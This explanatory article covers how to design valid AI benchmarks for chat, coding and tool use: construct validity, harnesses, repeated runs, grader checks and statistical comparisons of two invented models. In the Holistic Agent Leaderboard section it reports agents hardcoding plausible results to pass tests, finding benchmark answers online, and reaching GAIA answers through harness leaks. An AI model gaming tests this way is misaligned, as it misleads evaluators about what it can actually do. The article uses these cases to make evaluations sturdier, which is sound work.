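Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Nobody can observe coding ability directly, so researchers check whether a coding test's results relate to other results as expected. Two coding tests should rank models in much the same order, which psychologists call convergent evidence. A coding test's rankings should also match those of another coding test more closely than those of a chat test, which they call discriminant evidence. Without discriminant evidence, a "coding" score may only reflect how good a model is in general.

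For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on tests labelled "reasoning" often agreed as closely with rankings on "knowledge" tests as with each other. In one analysis, a shared answer and scoring format predicted agreement between two tests about twice as strongly as a shared subject did.

Some tests seem to be mislabeled. BBQ, for example, is meant to test social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests.

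These results don't show that chat and agentic coding are the same ability, because all the benchmarks used single exchanges and the models ranged from very small to very large. Most tests rank models similarly across such a wide range of sizes.

Many benchmarks lack good evidence of validity. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers considered almost half of those definitions contested. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark was valid, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The review stops at 2024 and excludes benchmarks that companies published independently, so it provides little evidence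 about the newest tests of agents.

### Two efforts to build on

Princeton's airline rankings are part of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. HAL's software keeps the model, the harness and the benchmark separate, so researchers can change one and hold the others fixed. It also logs every model call and its cost.

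The researchers used an AI tool to search some of these logs for particular behaviours, then checked a sample of its findings by hand. Some agents had written plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. In eight cases, agents had found a benchmark's answers online. Others had booked flights with the wrong credit card, which scores zero, just as giving up does, but would do far more harm in real use. In about 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks, the agent had met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. These obstacles did not necessarily cause the failures, but some of the failures were probably due to the test's set-up rather than the agent.

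Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) lists 26,597 runs, but the team has paused adding new models while it works on measuring reliability. HAL is therefore more useful as an example of how to design an evaluation than as a guide to the models of late 2026.

The Coding Agent Index from Artificial Analysis is more current. Since November 2026 it has averaged three benchmarks with equal weight:

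| Component | Tasks | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | 132 | Changes code in a real project so that a maintainer would accept it |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 66 | Completes a job on the command line |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA | 124 | Answers questions about how a repository works |

Each agent attempts every task three times. The components count equally, so one Terminal-Bench task has twice the weight of one FrontierCode task. The index has gone through eight versions since May 2026, so a score from the summer can't be compared with one from November.

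HAL doesn't test ordinary chat, and the Coding Agent Index covers only coding. An evaluation that reports separate results for chat, coding and tool use would need to add a chat test and score coding separately from other tool use.

### Defining the three abilities

In its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards agency NIST recommends defining an evaluation's objective before choosing benchmarks. The boundary between coding and tool use needs the most care, because a coding agent's shell commands are also tool calls. A workable rule is to let agents in the coding test edit files and run commands in an existing repository, and to give agents in the tool-use test only a written policy and business tools, such as a booking system. The chat test would have no tools.

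The scoring needs as much thought as the tasks. If voters judge chat, tests judge code and a database check judges tool use, a difference between the rankings could come from the scoring method instead of the ability. Measuring each ability in two ways makes it possible to tell:

| Ability | Automatic check | Human judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Share of checkable claims that are true | Blind votes by people like the intended users |
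| Coding | Hidden tests | Maintainers decide whether they would accept the change |
| Tool use | Final state of the records | Reviewers decide whether they would approve the conversation |

If the two coding measures agree with each other better than the hidden tests agree with the other automatic checks, the coding result probably reflects coding ability. If all three automatic checks agree closely with each other but poorly with the human judgments, the result more likely reflects the scoring method. Establishing either pattern takes results from many models, not just two.

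### Private tasks and two harnesses

Fresh or private tasks reduce contamination. Artificial Analysis doesn't release its FrontierCode tasks. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that NIST has started a programme that tests models on data their developers can't see. The programme begins with image analysis, so it doesn't yet help with coding or chat. However, outsiders can't check private tasks for the kind of faults that OpenAI found in SWE-bench. An evaluator could let independent reviewers see the tasks under a confidentiality agreement and publish each set once it is no longer in use.

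Even private tasks can leak through the harness. According to its *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, Princeton University closed three routes by which agents in HAL's general-purpose harness could reach the answers to GAIA, a set of research questions. The answers had been in a folder the agents could open, the file paths had contained the benchmark's name, and websites had hosted copies of the whole test.

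Each model should run both in a common harness and in its developer's own. The common harness keeps the software the same for every model, while the developer's harness shows what a customer would get. In HAL's tests on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, a harness built for coding beat the general-purpose one in 11 of 12 comparisons. Claude Opus 4.5 also did far better in Claude Code than in the harness HAL had been using on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. For chat, the common harness can be the same short set of instructions for every model, and the developer's own is its public chat application.

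### Repeated runs

An agent can get different results on the same task with the same settings. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, using three models in two harnesses. Each set-up's highest and lowest scores across ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

Setting the models' temperature to zero, which should make them always choose the most likely next token, didn't remove the variation between runs. In two such runs on one task, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens before the wording diverged slightly. In one run, the model then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

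Tool-use scores can vary even more on a single task. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) reports that a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another. Running each task several times gives a steadier average and makes it possible to report pass^k.

### Grading, and checking the grader

Hidden tests can grade every run, but experts can review only a sample. The sample should include some human work, as METR's did, because maintainers reject some human patches too. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a similar method for freelance projects, in which reviewers decide whether an agent's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. Claude Fable 5 met that standard on 15.8% of projects, the highest rate so far.

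Evaluators should test the grader before trusting its scores. They can give it the reference solution, which should pass, then an empty answer and some plausible wrong ones, which should fail. People should also read a sample of failed runs. When Princeton's team did this for Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, correcting the grading errors raised the score from 77.8% to 95.5%. Princeton now considers the benchmark solved, whereas the automatic score would have suggested that better models could still improve on it considerably.

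Passing runs need checking for shortcuts, as on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard. Under Artificial Analysis's rules, an agent keeps its score if it searches for the answer, finds nothing and then solves the task itself.

The formula behind a measure can also be wrong. Princeton's first measure of consistency gave a task zero unless the agent's runs all succeeded or all failed, so nine successes in ten scored the same as five in ten. The corrected measure is $(2\hat p - 1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the share of successful runs. It gives 0.64 for nine successes in ten and zero for five in ten.

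### What to publish

HAL encrypts the full logs it publishes so that people can inspect them but scrapers collecting training data can't easily read them. Readers also need results for each task to compare two models precisely.

Every score should be reported with the cost and time of the run. On one of HAL's web-browsing tests, two agents were two percentage points apart in accuracy, but one cost $171 to run and the other $1,577. Artificial Analysis reports how often a model refuses a task on safety grounds. Its coding tests include some security work, and a refusal that ends the attempt scores zero, so without this figure readers could mistake a model's refusals for a lack of ability.

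The report should list every version a developer submitted, including those it withdrew, because the best of several private versions tends to score high partly by luck.

### How many tasks a comparison needs

Suppose two invented models, Alder and Birch, each attempt 500 coding tasks once. Alder passes 60% and Birch 65%. With the standard formula, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends for comparing separately reported scores, the standard error of the difference is

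$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{500} + \frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{500}} \approx 0.031$$

or about 3 percentage points. The 95% margin is roughly twice that, so Birch's true lead could be anywhere from −1 to 11 points. The test hasn't established that Birch is better.

This formula treats the two scores as if they came from different tasks. If both models attempted the same tasks, an evaluator can compare them task by task:

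| | Birch passes | Birch fails |
|---|---|---|
| Alder passes | 252 | 48 |
| Alder fails | 73 | 127 |

On 379 tasks the models had the same result, which says nothing about which is better. Of the 121 tasks that only one of them passed, Birch passed 73 and Alder 48. If $b$ and $c$ are these two counts and $n$ is the number of tasks, the standard error becomes

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\frac{b+c}{n} - \left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2} \approx 0.022$$

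or 2.2 points. The range for Birch's lead is now 0.7 to 9.3 points, which excludes zero. McNemar's test, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists for paired pass/fail results, leads to the same conclusion. If the models were equally good, a split as uneven as 73 to 48 would occur only 2–3% of the time.

The invented counts are realistic. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models on many tests, including SWE-bench Verified. It found that the paired standard error of the difference between two models' scores is usually about as large as the standard error of one model's score, which is 2.2 points for a 60% score on 500 tasks.

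If Birch really is five points better, a test with 500 tasks would detect the difference only about 63% of the time, even with pairing. Detecting it 80% of the time, a common target, would take about 750 tasks with pairing, or nearly 1,500 per model without it.

Repeated runs can help instead. Wang found that chance variation between runs usually contributes more to the paired error than the choice of tasks does. If half of the variance comes from chance variation between runs, running each of the 500 tasks three times lowers the standard error to 1.8 points and raises the chance of detecting the difference to 80%.

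For the same number of task attempts, adding tasks is better than repeating them, because repeats can't correct for an unrepresentative set of tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark per agent, and a one-point improvement about 36. Those figures account only for variation between runs, so repeating the benchmark that often can show which agent is better on its 500 tasks, but not whether that agent would also be better on similar tasks.

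Tasks from one project also tend to resemble each other, so they provide less information than the same number of independent tasks. Miller found that allowing for related questions made the standard error up to three times as large on reading tests. Nearly half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from Django, so its true margins of error are probably wider than the simple formulas give.

### Costs

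HAL's 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, less than $2 each, but long tasks with the newest models cost far more. The coding part of this design needs 3,000 runs per model (500 tasks, each attempted three times in each of two harnesses). On Arena's Coding Index, the median task with Claude Fable 5.2 cost $33. If the average run here cost that much, the total for that model would be about $100,000. If an expert needs half an hour per patch, reviewing 100 patches from each of two models takes 100 hours. Someone also has to write the private tasks and replace them when they leak.

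A small company can run a shorter test on its own past work. A test with 100 paired tasks would reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more, which is enough to reject an unsuitable model but not to rank two good ones.

### A specimen report

The table shows how the results for Alder and Birch might look. The coding tests now have three runs per task, and the tool-use test has 300 tasks with four runs each. Differences are Birch minus Alder, in percentage points, with 95% margins of error.

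| Measure | Alder | Birch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chat** | | | |
| Share of 2,000 votes between the two | 54% | 46% | −8 ± 4 |
| Checkable claims that are true | 91% | 93% | +2 ± 1 |
| **Coding** | | | |
| Pass rate, common harness | 60% at $1.20 per task | 65% at $3.40 per task | +5 ± 3.5 |
| Pass rate, developer's harness | 66% at $1.50 per task | 67% at $3.10 per task | +1 ± 3.5 |
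| Patches accepted, of 100 that passed | 52% | 55% | +3 ± 14 |
| Median time, developer's harness | 9 minutes | 24 minutes | – |
| **Tool use** | | | |
| Pass rate | 82% | 85% | +3 ± 4 |
| pass^4 | 55% | 72% | +17 ± 6 |
| Conversations approved, of 100 | 74% | 80% | +6 ± 12 |
| Runs with a forbidden change to records | 17 of 1,200 | 6 of 1,200 | – |
| **Versions submitted** | 6 | 1 | – |

The plain average of vote share, coding pass rate in the common harness and tool-use pass rate is 65.3 for both models. This single index would be easier to read than three separate results, but it would not distinguish the models.

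Someone who wants one model for everything needs an overall index like this, and an average is usually less noisy than its parts. The study by Desai and colleagues also suggests that separate labels often add little when the models differ widely in general ability. Artificial Analysis combines its three coding tests because they cover different parts of the work, but it also publishes the separate scores and warns that a higher index doesn't make an agent best for every workflow.

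Alder and Birch have the same average but suit different buyers, so the average does not help a buyer choose between them. Equal weights are right only for someone who cares equally about all three abilities. An index is most useful for making a shortlist, and the separate results are most useful for choosing from it.

A chat service for casual conversation would probably choose Alder, since users prefer it. Alder's developer submitted six versions and released the one with the most votes, so the service should collect new votes on that version before choosing. A service that answers medical or legal questions might prefer Birch, because 7% of its claims are false, compared with 9% of Alder's.

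For a coding team, the choice depends on the harness. In the common harness, Birch solves five more tasks per hundred than Alder for an extra $220. That is $44 per additional task, which is cheap if a programmer would otherwise spend an hour on it. But when each model runs in its own developer's harness, Alder does about as well as Birch for less than half the price and in much less time. A team that can use Alder's harness should choose Alder. The expert review is too small to separate the two models, but it shows that programmers will have to check patches from either one.

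The choice is clearest for the automated service desk, where the results favor Birch. The models' average pass rates are too close to separate them, but Birch completes 72% of tasks in all four attempts and Alder only 55%. Birch also made fewer forbidden changes, although the counts are small and several may come from the same task. Princeton's researchers argue that moderate reliability is enough for coding assistants because people review their work, but that unpredictable failures in 10% of cases are unacceptable without such review. By that standard, neither model is ready to work unattended. The company could use Birch to prepare refunds and cancellations and have an employee approve each one.
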